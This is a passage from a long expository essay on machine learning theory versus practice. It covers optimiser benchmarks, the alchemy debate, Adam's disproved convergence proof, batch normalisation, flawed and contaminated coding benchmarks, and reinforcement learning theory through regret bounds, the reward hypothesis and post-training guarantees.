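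*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers, all tuned with equal care, and found much smaller gains over AdamW than earlier papers had claimed. The ranking often changed during training, so a comparison that stopped early could pick the wrong winner. The best alternatives had a modest speed advantage that shrank as the models grew, to 1.1 times AdamW's speed at 1.2 billion parameters. The study did not test larger models, where a saving would matter most. A similar comparison from the same month, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), found that some methods beat AdamW only for certain lengths of training.

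Two runs with identical settings give slightly different scores because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the best of 20 runs is on average about 0.56 points above the mean. A researcher who compares the best of 20 runs with a single run of the baseline will therefore usually find an improvement, even if the new method is no better.

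Anyone can copy the code, the data and often the model, so experiments are easier to repeat in AI than in most sciences. But Nguyen points out that conclusions about which algorithm is better often change with the set-up. He adds that most AI research is exploratory. Researchers start from a baseline they can reproduce and look for something that beats it, and they rarely set out to confirm a prediction.

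Foundational theory differs from this on nearly every point.

| | Foundational theory | Applied machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Object studied | A class of problems or algorithms with a mathematical definition | A particular system, with its data and computing budget |
| Assumptions | Stated in the theorem, such as independent examples or a convex loss | Mostly unstated, such as that the test resembles real use |
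| Kind of claim | In every case that meets the assumptions, the error stays below a bound | Method B scored higher than method A on this test at this scale |
| What counts as evidence | A proof | A fair comparison that other people can repeat |
| Typical way of going wrong | Real systems do not meet the assumptions, or the bound is too loose to be useful | A weak baseline, a lucky run or a faulty test |

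Learning mechanics falls between the two columns, because its claims come from calculation but stand or fall by experiment.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley won an award at NIPS, the leading machine learning conference, for a ten-year-old paper on random features, a way of approximating kernel methods with less computation. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said, "Machine learning has become alchemy," as Synced (2017) reported. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by a computer scientist, explains that the field depends on more and more tricks that work well but are very poorly understood. The comparison gives the field some credit, since alchemists made many useful discoveries. The blogger compares alchemy with cryptography before Claude Shannon, when people also built working systems without a theory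 of why they worked.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, the computer before computer science. Theorists prefer simple phenomena, he wrote, and take up a complicated one only when it becomes important in practice. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years over the lack of a guarantee that training would converge, even though the networks worked. He compared sticking to methods that have a theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else.

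LeCun's history leaves out cases where theory came first. Turing described a universal machine in 1936, several years before anyone built an electronic computer. Nguyen names spaceflight and semiconductors as technologies that grew out of theory, and in machine learning, so did boosting, support vector machines and μP. Simon and colleagues accept the steam engine and the aeroplane as cases where the technology came first, but they draw a different lesson from them, because aerodynamics later led to better aircraft and explained how birds fly.

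The point about neural networks is stronger, though the lack of guarantees was probably not the only reason for their decline. Nguyen attributes their later success largely to better hardware and larger datasets, which researchers in the 1990s did not have. Still, if researchers had accepted only methods with proofs, they would have avoided neural networks, the field's most productive method so far.

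In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical work speeds everyone up and fixes immediate problems. He said the trouble was pedagogy, not a lack of theory, and that "math for math's sake won't help". In his view, people like LeCun have acquired their intuitions from a huge number of experiments, but they talk about entire models rather than small building blocks, so their work looks like magic to a newcomer. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" from them. LeCun did not object to that, and the two ended up disagreeing mainly about tone and how urgent the problem was.

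### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward, makes a more radical argument against relying on insight. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he claims that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that make use of computing power work best in the end, by a large margin.

Sutton says researchers keep missing this because the available computing power barely changes during a typical project, so building in human knowledge looks like the only way to make progress. Over a slightly longer period, computing power grows enormously. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps at first, but then the gains level off, and the knowledge complicates the system and hinders further progress. Eventually someone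 gets better results by relying on more computation instead.

He gives four cases. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. These networks keep only a few built-in assumptions, such as that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the image.

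Sutton's argument depends on his claim that the benefit of built-in knowledge levels off. If such knowledge let a system get the same result with a fifth of the computation at every scale, it would be as useful in ten years as it is today. The four cases support his claim, but he chose them himself, and they don't prove that the benefit of every kind of knowledge levels off. The optimisers that lose their advantage over AdamW as models grow show a similar pattern, although they contain no knowledge of any particular subject.

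Sutton's argument leaves room for ideas, since search and learning are themselves ideas. Alpha-beta pruning, which can let a chess program look up to twice as far ahead with the same computation, relies on an insight about search rather than chess. Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same training compute because Hoffmann and colleagues had worked out a better way to use it. Sutton's essay makes a persuasive case against relying on insight into the world a system has to deal with, but a much weaker one against relying on insight into how to use computation.

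Sutton's view also counts against trying to formalise intelligence by describing what minds contain. He calls those contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thinks people should build into AI systems only the methods that can discover them.

### Testing in place of understanding

Nguyen divides rigour in AI into three kinds. Conceptual rigour means clear terms and explicit assumptions. Epistemic rigour is the set of standards a field uses to gain knowledge, such as proofs, controlled experiments and predictions that could turn out false. Operational rigour is the ability to build systems that reliably meet a stated performance standard, which requires thorough testing and monitoring.

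Every branch of engineering needs operational rigour, but when aircraft engineers test a design, theory already constrains how it will behave. Medicine is closer to AI, since doctors use treatments whose mechanism they only partly understand. Nguyen argues that in AI, existing theory often neither limits nor predicts how a system will behave and fail, so operational rigour "substitutes for" understanding.

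Nguyen explains that this approach has worked so well because an AI benchmark is both a measurement and a target. Engineers can change a system, see the new score and change it again, which practical and ethical constraints rule out in medicine. They can therefore improve a system without a theory of it, and each new generation of models has abilities and faults that theorists have not yet studied. Nguyen regards this gap between practice and theory as a feature of deep learning, not of AI as such. People could follow every step of the older programs that reasoned with explicit rules, though these programs broke down outside carefully limited settings, and theory guided much of the work on statistical learning before deep networks.

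Testing can substitute for understanding only under the conditions that the tests cover. Engineers can accurately measure a network's error rate on fresh images without understanding the network, but the result applies only to images of the same kind. Nguyen mentions image classifiers that recognise cows much better on grass than on a beach. A test set of cows in pastures would not reveal this fault, but someone who knew that the classifier relied on the background would predict it.

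### Adam and its faulty proof

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, and offered a proof that it converges on convex problems, the bowl-shaped ones on which plain gradient descent works reliably. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018) showed that the proof was wrong and the theorem was false.

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. It changes the weight by $-\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. After each new gradient $g$, it updates $v$ to $\beta v + (1-\beta)g^2$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so older gradients count for less.

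The counterexample has a single weight $x$, confined to the range from −1 to 1, and losses that cycle through $3x$, $-x$ and $-x$. Their sum is $x$, which is smallest at $x = -1$. Plain gradient descent reaches this point because the gradients 3, −1 and −1 move $x$ by $-3\eta+\eta+\eta = -\eta$ per cycle. In Adam with $\beta = 0.1$ and, for simplicity, $m$ equal to the latest gradient, $v$ settles into a pattern after a few cycles.

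| Loss | Gradient | $v$ | Change in $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x$ | 3 | 8.21 | $-1.05\eta$ |
| $-x$ | −1 | 1.72 | $+0.76\eta$ |
| $-x$ | −1 | 1.07 | $+0.97\eta$ |

In total, $x$ moves by $+0.68\eta$ per cycle, so it drifts to 1, the worst point in the range. The large gradient raises $v$ immediately, which reduces its own step to about the size of the others. By the next step, most of that increase in $v$ is gone. Kingma and Ba's proof had in effect assumed that the factor $\eta/\sqrt v$ never grows, but here it nearly triples within two steps. Reddi and colleagues proposed giving the algorithm a "long-term memory", for instance by using the largest $v$ so far in place of the current one. In the example, this changes the total to $-0.35\eta$, so $x$ moves in the right direction.

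Engineers kept using Adam. Their evidence was a vast number of successful training runs, which the counterexample did not invalidate. Even a correct proof would not have applied to neural networks, because their losses are not convex. *Navigating LLM Valley* describes AdamW as still the dominant baseline in 2026.

Theorists have since explained part of the gap. With the usual setting of $\beta = 0.999$, $v$ barely changes within a cycle and Adam solves the example above. Reddi and colleagues could still make Adam fail at any fixed setting by making the large gradients rarer and larger, but that means choosing the problem after the setting. Yushun Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that practitioners choose the setting after the problem, and proved that for a given problem Adam gets close to a point where the gradient is zero if $\beta$ is large enough. Zaheer, Reddi and colleagues,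 in *Adaptive Methods for Nonconvex Optimization*, found that larger batches also help. In the example, a batch that contains all three losses has a gradient of 1/3 every time, so $v$ no longer decays between large gradients.

Research on the subject continues in two papers from 2026, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* and *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*. The second cites *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions*, a preprint by Tetiana Parshakova and colleagues about a newer optimiser that is also popular for language models.

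Keeping Adam was reasonable, but the theory was still useful. It identified the danger of data with rare but very important examples, which no number of successful runs on other data would have revealed.

### Batch normalisation and its faulty explanation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. For each unit in a layer, it subtracts the mean of the unit's outputs over the current batch and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit produces 10, 12, 14 and 16 on four images, the normalised values are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The network then applies a learned scale and shift. Networks with batch normalisation train faster, and the technique spread quickly.

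Ioffe and Szegedy also argued that batch normalisation works by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. While a network trains, the distribution of each layer's inputs keeps changing because the earlier layers are changing too. The explanation sounds plausible, and many people repeated it. Rahimi used it as an example in his 2017 speech, complaining that nobody had backed it with a theorem or an experiment.

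A few months later, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained three versions of VGG, a standard image network: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalisation layer. The noise changed from step to step, so the later layers received less stable inputs than in the plain network. If batch normalisation helped by stabilising these inputs, the noisy version should have trained worst, but it trained better than the plain network. Ordinary batch normalisation also did not reliably reduce the shift in inputs, and other kinds of normalisation increased it while still improving training.

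Santurkar and colleagues offered a different explanation. They measured how much the loss and its gradient vary along the direction of a training step, and found less variation in networks with batch normalisation. The gradient therefore stays reliable over a longer distance, and engineers can take larger steps. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) notes that their supporting theorem needs assumptions of its own, and explores another possibility. Doubling all the weights that feed a unit doubles its outputs, their mean and their standard deviation, so the normalised values stay the same. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, and training can adjust its direction and length separately. A simpler technique that also separates direction from length gives a similar speed-up in training. The two explanations are compatible, but neither is supported by a test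 as decisive as the one that refuted the original.

Exposing the mistake took an experiment in which the network produced a different result from the one the explanation predicted. No benchmark could have exposed it, because a network gets the same score whichever explanation is correct. This was the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi had asked for, and it required hardly any mathematics.

### When the benchmark is wrong

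A faulty test does more damage when tests take the place of theory. In a talk titled *The emerging science of benchmarks*, Hardt (2024) remarked that the field has done a great deal with benchmarks since the 1980s but knows little about them. He and others have begun to study benchmarks mathematically.

A test set can become unreliable through repeated use, even if nobody sees the answers. Suppose it has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor may submit as many sets of answers as she likes and see the score of each. She submits 1,000 sets of answers chosen by coin toss, which all score close to 50%. She reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all the sets on each question. The resulting answers score about 60%, although she has not read any of the questions. Hardt and Avrim Blum described an attack of this kind in 2015.

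Real competition seems to do much less harm than this. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. Hardt's defence of benchmarks relies on such findings that the ranking of models often carries over to new data even when their scores may not.

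Ranking models also calls for a different kind of test. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that Hardt's group found it best, when annotators are unreliable, to collect one label per item and spend the rest of the budget on more items. For example, suppose annotators answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and there is money for 3,000 labels. With one label on each of 3,000 items, the measured gap between two models is on average 60% of the true gap. With three labels on each of 1,000 items and a majority vote, it is 79%, but the random error is 1.7 times as large, so it is harder to tell which model is better. The group also proved that if people keep expanding a benchmark with items that the current models get wrong, it can stop producing progress after a few rounds.

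*Position* (2025), a paper that opposes giving AI systems tests designed for people, accepts Hardt's case but limits it to models trained on the same data. Companies train their language models on different, mostly secret data, some of which may contain the test.

This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a leading test of programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. Hidden tests taken from the original repair check the result. Expert engineers reviewed every task in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks.

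They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that weren't in the task description. One accepted a solution only if it contained a function named `get_annotation`, a name missing from the description. In another 26, the tests checked for additional features. One of these tasks described a single bug, but its tests checked for fixes to three. The remaining seven had other problems. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a programmer with no inside information could hardly expect to score above 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%.

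OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and found that all three had inside information, since each could reproduce the original repairs or exact details of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out a task's description and repair when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months. However, the flaw rate of 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI examined only tasks that were difficult for its model. Tests that are too lenient would be more common among the tasks that models pass.

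OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). Some of these tasks are too easy because their tests let incomplete solutions pass, but by either count, roughly a quarter of the benchmark has flaws that mostly work against correct solutions. A score of 80.3% is therefore higher than one would expect from a programmer who had only the task descriptions.

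OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models. These tasks cost far more than ones collected automatically from public code, and they have to stay private so that they don't end up in training data. This means outsiders can't check them for flaws the way they can check public ones.

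## The theory of agents that act over time

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, whereas a spam filter's verdict on one message does not affect which message arrives next. The agent may therefore have to give up reward now to get more later. The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that the next state will be $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The model treats the agent as separate from the states, although a real robot is part of the world it acts in.

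A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value in a state is the total reward it collects from there on average, with later rewards counting for less. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now. The highest value that any policy can achieve, $V^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

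The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states the action may lead to.

For example, a worker can take a job that pays 1 every year, or train for a year without pay and then earn 2 in every later year. With a discount of 0.9, the value $x$ of the first job satisfies $x = 1 + 0.9x$, so it is 10. The second job is worth 20 when she starts it, because $20 = 2 + 0.9 \times 20$. She has to train for a year first, so choosing the training is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18$, and she should train. With a discount of $\gamma$, the two choices are worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the preference reverses when $\gamma$ falls below 0.5. At 0.4, the values are about 1.67 and 1.33. The mathematics does not determine the right discount, so whoever sets up the problem has to choose it.

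A program can solve the Bellman equation by starting from any guess at the values and repeatedly replacing it with the result of evaluating the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so when $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds reduce it to less than 1% of its initial size. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) notes that methods of this kind find an optimal policy in polynomial time. MDPs therefore meet the first three of the four standards when the probabilities are known and the states are few enough to list.

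### Learning by trial and error

Usually the agent doesn't know the probabilities and has to find out what its actions do, which is called exploration. While exploring, it gives up reward that it could have earned by acting on what it already knows.

Exploring at random can be extremely slow. Suppose an agent faces a line of 20 rooms, each with two buttons. One button opens the way to the next room, the other sends the agent back to the start, and the only reward is in the last room. An agent that presses buttons at random needs about a million trips on average, because it has to guess right 20 times in a row. An agent that remembers where each button led, and assumes that any untried button leads to the reward, needs at most 21 trips, because each failure eliminates one wrong button.

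Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, the reward an agent loses, compared with the best policy, while it learns. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, study an agent that plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1. In the worst environment of this size, the expected regret of any learner is at least a constant times

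$$\sqrt{H^3SAK}.$$

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) came close to this limit by making the assumption about untried buttons precise. Its algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from observed frequencies and adds a bonus to the value of each action, which shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. It then solves the Bellman equation with these inflated values and follows the resulting policy. If the optimism is justified, the agent does well, and if not, it discovers its mistake. Zamir and colleagues found that the usual bonuses are slightly too large, which had left a logarithmic factor between the algorithms and the limit. Their bonuses shrink faster and remove that factor once $K$ is large enough.

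With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, the formula gives a regret of about 632,000, ignoring the constant. The largest possible regret, $HK$, is 10 million, so this is an average loss of 0.63 out of a possible 10 per episode. With 100 times as many episodes, the average loss falls to 0.063. The bound is informative only when $K$ exceeds roughly $HSA$, here 4,000 episodes, because below that it is larger than $HK$.

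This makes the bound useless for screens and text. A black-and-white screen of 100 by 100 pixels can show $2^{10{,}000}$ images, about $10^{3{,}010}$. If each one is a state, the agent needs more than $10^{3{,}010}$ episodes before the bound rules anything out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible passages of 100 tokens. A better proof would not help, since the lower bound applies to every learner. It covers environments in which nothing learned in one state applies to any other, so an agent there has to visit the states one by one.

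The screens of a real game resemble one another. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys bounds that exploit such resemblance by replacing the number of states with a measure of structure, much as the VC dimension replaces the number of rules. One such measure, the Bellman rank, is the rank of a table with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate value function. Each entry records how badly the candidate violates the Bellman equation in the states that the policy reaches. If a few rows determine all the others, the rank is low, and an agent can learn from a manageable number of episodes. The difficulty is then to show that a given game or robot has this structure. Steier also lists open problems about how data, structure and computation interact, which current theory cannot resolve.

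### Hidden states

So far the agent has known which state it is in. But a poker player doesn't see the other players' cards, and a robot in a building with identical corridors may not know which floor it is on. In a partially observable MDP, the agent receives only observations that depend on the state, and has to base each action on everything it has seen. If it has 4 actions and each step brings one of 10 observations, there are about $10^{32}$ possible histories of actions and observations after 20 steps, and a complete plan has to cover them all.

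The agent can summarise its history as a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. The Bellman equation holds for beliefs as it does for states. But even with two states there are infinitely many beliefs, because the probability of the first state can be any number between 0 and 1.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning a fixed number of steps ahead is PSPACE-complete when states are hidden. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and all known algorithms for it take an enormous amount of time in the worst case. They also showed that, even after unlimited computation in advance, a fast program with a modest memory most likely could not carry out the optimal policy in every case. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, restricting the search to policies with a short description makes the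 problem somewhat easier, but still far from feasible in the worst case.

With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives an intuitive explanation. A search eventually finds a good enough plan if one exists, but otherwise it may go on for ever without establishing that there is none, because there are infinitely many probability distributions over the finitely many states.

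Discounting makes this result less limiting. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the value, so a planner can stop there and still be within 0.01 of the optimum. It must still solve the PSPACE-complete problem for those 66 steps. These are worst-case results, and programs do play poker well, but no general method has a guarantee like the one for MDPs with visible states.

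### Doors that close for good

Regret bounds for episodes also assume that the agent gets a fresh start each time. Without one, a single mistake can reduce the reward at every later step. For example, an agent may face two doors in a hallway, where opening either door permanently locks the other. One door leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to no reward. The good door is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another.

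The agent has to choose before it has any evidence. If it goes left with probability $p$, then over $T$ steps it loses $(1-p)T$ on average in the first world and $pT$ in the second. One of these is at least $T/2$, so every learner, even an ideal one such as AIXI, has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two worlds. The no-free-lunch theorem also shows that a learner must assume something about its problem, but more data can help in that setting, whereas here the useful data arrive only after the mistake.

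Bounds for agents that never restart avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) cites a well-known bound by Thomas Jaksch and colleagues that grows, apart from logarithms, as $DS\sqrt{AT}$. The diameter $D$ is the average time the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. If an agent can never get back through the wrong door, $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

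Engineers deal with traps by training the agent in a simulator, where crashing a car does no damage, or by giving it knowledge in advance, such as recordings of people who avoided the trap. Both methods can work well, but they come with no guarantee for environments the designer has not foreseen.

### How acting differs from learning from examples

In supervised learning, the same messages arrive whatever rule the program is considering, so 370 labelled messages could test a million spam lists at once. Each label also shows the right answer, whereas a reward only scores the action the agent took. A doctor who prescribes one drug sees how the patient responds to it, but not how the patient would have responded to another.

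An agent's actions also affect the data it learns from. As its policy changes, so do the states it visits, so its experiences are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution. A PAC guarantee for the individual decisions is therefore not enough. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a human driver and disagrees with the driver in 1% of the recorded situations. If its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of making 100 decisions without an error. After the first error, the car may be somewhere the human never drove, where the 1% figure no longer applies.

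When a program learns from labelled data, the labels define its goal, which is to reproduce them. An agent's designer has to specify the goal separately, and an MDP can express it only as a reward.

### Whether reward can express every goal

Many researchers assume the reward hypothesis, which claims that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes Sutton's 2004 formulation of the hypothesis and assumes it is true, but adds that it deserves a more thorough philosophical treatment.

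Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that rewards based only on the current state and action cannot express some tasks. For example, a delivery van alternates between two roads, and its owner wants it to drive on the same side of both but does not care which side. A reward can only assign a number to each side of each road. Whatever the four numbers are, the totals for "left on both" and "right on both" have the same sum as the totals for the two mixed policies, so the two consistent policies cannot both score higher than both mixed ones.

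Abel and colleagues also found efficient algorithms that determine whether a task has a suitable reward and construct one if it does. The algorithms require a finite environment that the designer knows precisely, which limits their use for harder problems, such as writing a reward for a robot in someone's kitchen.

The van's owner can solve the problem by adding the last side used to the state and rewarding a match. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on what information the reward can use. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out five conditions that a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility. Preferences must rank any two options, be consistent, stay the same when both options are mixed with the same third one, and not treat any outcome as infinitely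 better or worse than others. The fifth is, roughly, that if one future is better than another, it must remain better when the same step precedes both. The owner's preferences violate this axiom as long as the state leaves out the last side used, because the better side of the second road depends on what happened on the first.

Abel and Dabney co-wrote both papers with others, so the difference between the papers is more a correction of the question than a dispute. Researchers still disagree about whether reasonable goals satisfy the axioms. A firm may want as many deliveries as possible while keeping the risk of an accident to at most 1%. It prefers a plan with ten deliveries and a 1% risk to one with five deliveries and no risk. If a coin toss decides between each plan and a third one with a 1.5% risk, the overall risk is 1.25% for the mixture with the first plan and 0.75% for the mixture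 with the second. Only the second mixture is within the limit, so the firm's preference reverses, which violates the axiom about mixing. One can call the firm irrational, or argue that a limit on risk is a good goal that a single number cannot express.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by using several reward signals instead of one. For the van, one signal can give a penalty of 1 for driving on the left of the first road and 1 for driving on the right of the second, and another can penalise the opposite choices. The consistent policies then get a penalty of 1 on each signal, while each mixed policy gets 2 on one of them. The owner can therefore allow only the consistent policies by limiting the penalty on each signal to 1. However, the Bellman equation maximises a single number, and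 methods based on it do not carry over unchanged to several signals.

### What a capable agent must contain

An older dispute is whether an agent needs a model of its world at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to it directly. Many successful agents are "model-free", meaning their designers gave them no component for predicting what happens next. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that sufficiently general agents nevertheless contain the information needed to make such predictions.

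The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other, which rules out traps. The agent is deterministic. It accepts goals that consist of up to $n$ stages, such as reaching one state and then another, or that offer a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

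$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a lever might open a gate with an unknown probability. For each number $k$, the agent chooses between two buttons. If it presses green, it succeeds if the gate opens at most $k$ times in the next 100 pulls. If it presses red, it succeeds if the gate opens more than $k$ times. If the true probability is 0.3, a perfect agent presses red for every $k$ up to 29 and green from 30 onwards. This switching point shows that the gate opens about 30 times in 100. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two bets are almost equally good, which makes the estimate less exact.

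With $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of 101 stages, the error is at most 0.07, and with 1,001 stages it is at most 0.02. But for a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound at 101 stages is 0.005, five times the probability itself, so a competent agent may have no information about an unlikely disaster. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even when such an agent acts optimally, the transition probabilities cannot be inferred from its behaviour.

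The bets make the result less surprising, since an agent that reliably picks the likelier of two outcomes must in some sense encode their odds. Few people would require a general agent to be good at such bets, though the proof needs only a small number of them. The condition on $\delta$ is also strict, because a single goal at which the agent always fails makes the bound trivial. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues' agents failed completely at some goals, yet the average error of the recovered model was low and fell as the goals got longer, much as the theorem predicts.

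*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. An agent that chooses partly at random still reveals the probabilities, though less accurately, if $\delta$ is below one half. A version of the theorem also holds when the agent sees only part of the state. Cifuentes's result also requires far fewer goals.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that one can view even a policy as containing a model implicitly. Richens and colleagues use it to mean only that the policy determines approximate transition probabilities, and don't claim that the agent uses these to plan. Their theorem still implies that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its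 environment, so Brooks's approach can't avoid that work.

### Guarantees for language models trained by reward

Companies train a language model first on text and then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model answers prompts, a checker or another model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the average score. The theory of MDPs had some influence on this practice. PPO, a widely used algorithm, grew out of work in the early 2000s that proved under what conditions a small change to a policy is sure to improve it. But *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that tuning still takes extensive trial and error, and that even the developers of leading open models disagree about which objective to optimise.

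Huang and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the entire response as a single action. Their bounds depend on the coverage of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) instead of the number of possible texts, which is too large to give a useful bound. Coverage is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability that the base model produces a best response, so lower is better. If coverage is 6, drawing 600 responses per prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one misses a best response at most 1% of the time, with no further training. Training ought to do about as well for a similar effort.

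The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, can fail badly at this. It pushes each response up or down by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. Suppose the best response has a probability of 15% and a reward of 1, a decent one has 75% and 0.9, and a useless one has 10% and 0. The average reward is 0.825. The decent response gets a push of 0.056 and the best one only 0.026, so the best response becomes less likely even though the average reward rises. In this example the best response recovers later. Huang and colleagues constructed a case, with a coverage of at most 6, in which it nearly disappears before recovering. The number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward is then exponential in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so reducing the remaining gap to a quarter roughly squares the number of steps.

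They expect such collapses in practice too, but the construction depends on graded rewards. If a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward on a single prompt is the probability of a right answer, so one cannot rise while the other falls. When many prompts share weights, the average reward across them could still rise while the probability of a right answer on one of them falls.

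A common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from the base model, but a penalty weak enough to let the model improve does not prevent the collapse. Huang and colleagues prove that a strong penalty works if the algorithm regularly resets the reference point to the latest version of the model. With a coverage of 6 and a penalty of ordinary strength, 100 resets bring the average reward to within 0.025 of the maximum. This requires each round to come extremely close to its own target, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ or less. Some versions of PPO and the related GRPO already use resets, as do the methods behind the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so the theory offers a reason for an existing practice.

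The complete guarantees, which cover both the number of responses and the number of training steps, apply to a model whose internal features are frozen and whose reward is a weighted sum of those features. Real training changes the features. Another result allows any finite class of models, but it assumes that each round of optimisation succeeds, and the number of responses it requires grows with the logarithm of the class size. For 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, a coverage of 6 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about $5\times10^{14}$ responses before constants. The bounds for finite classes had the same problem with deep networks.

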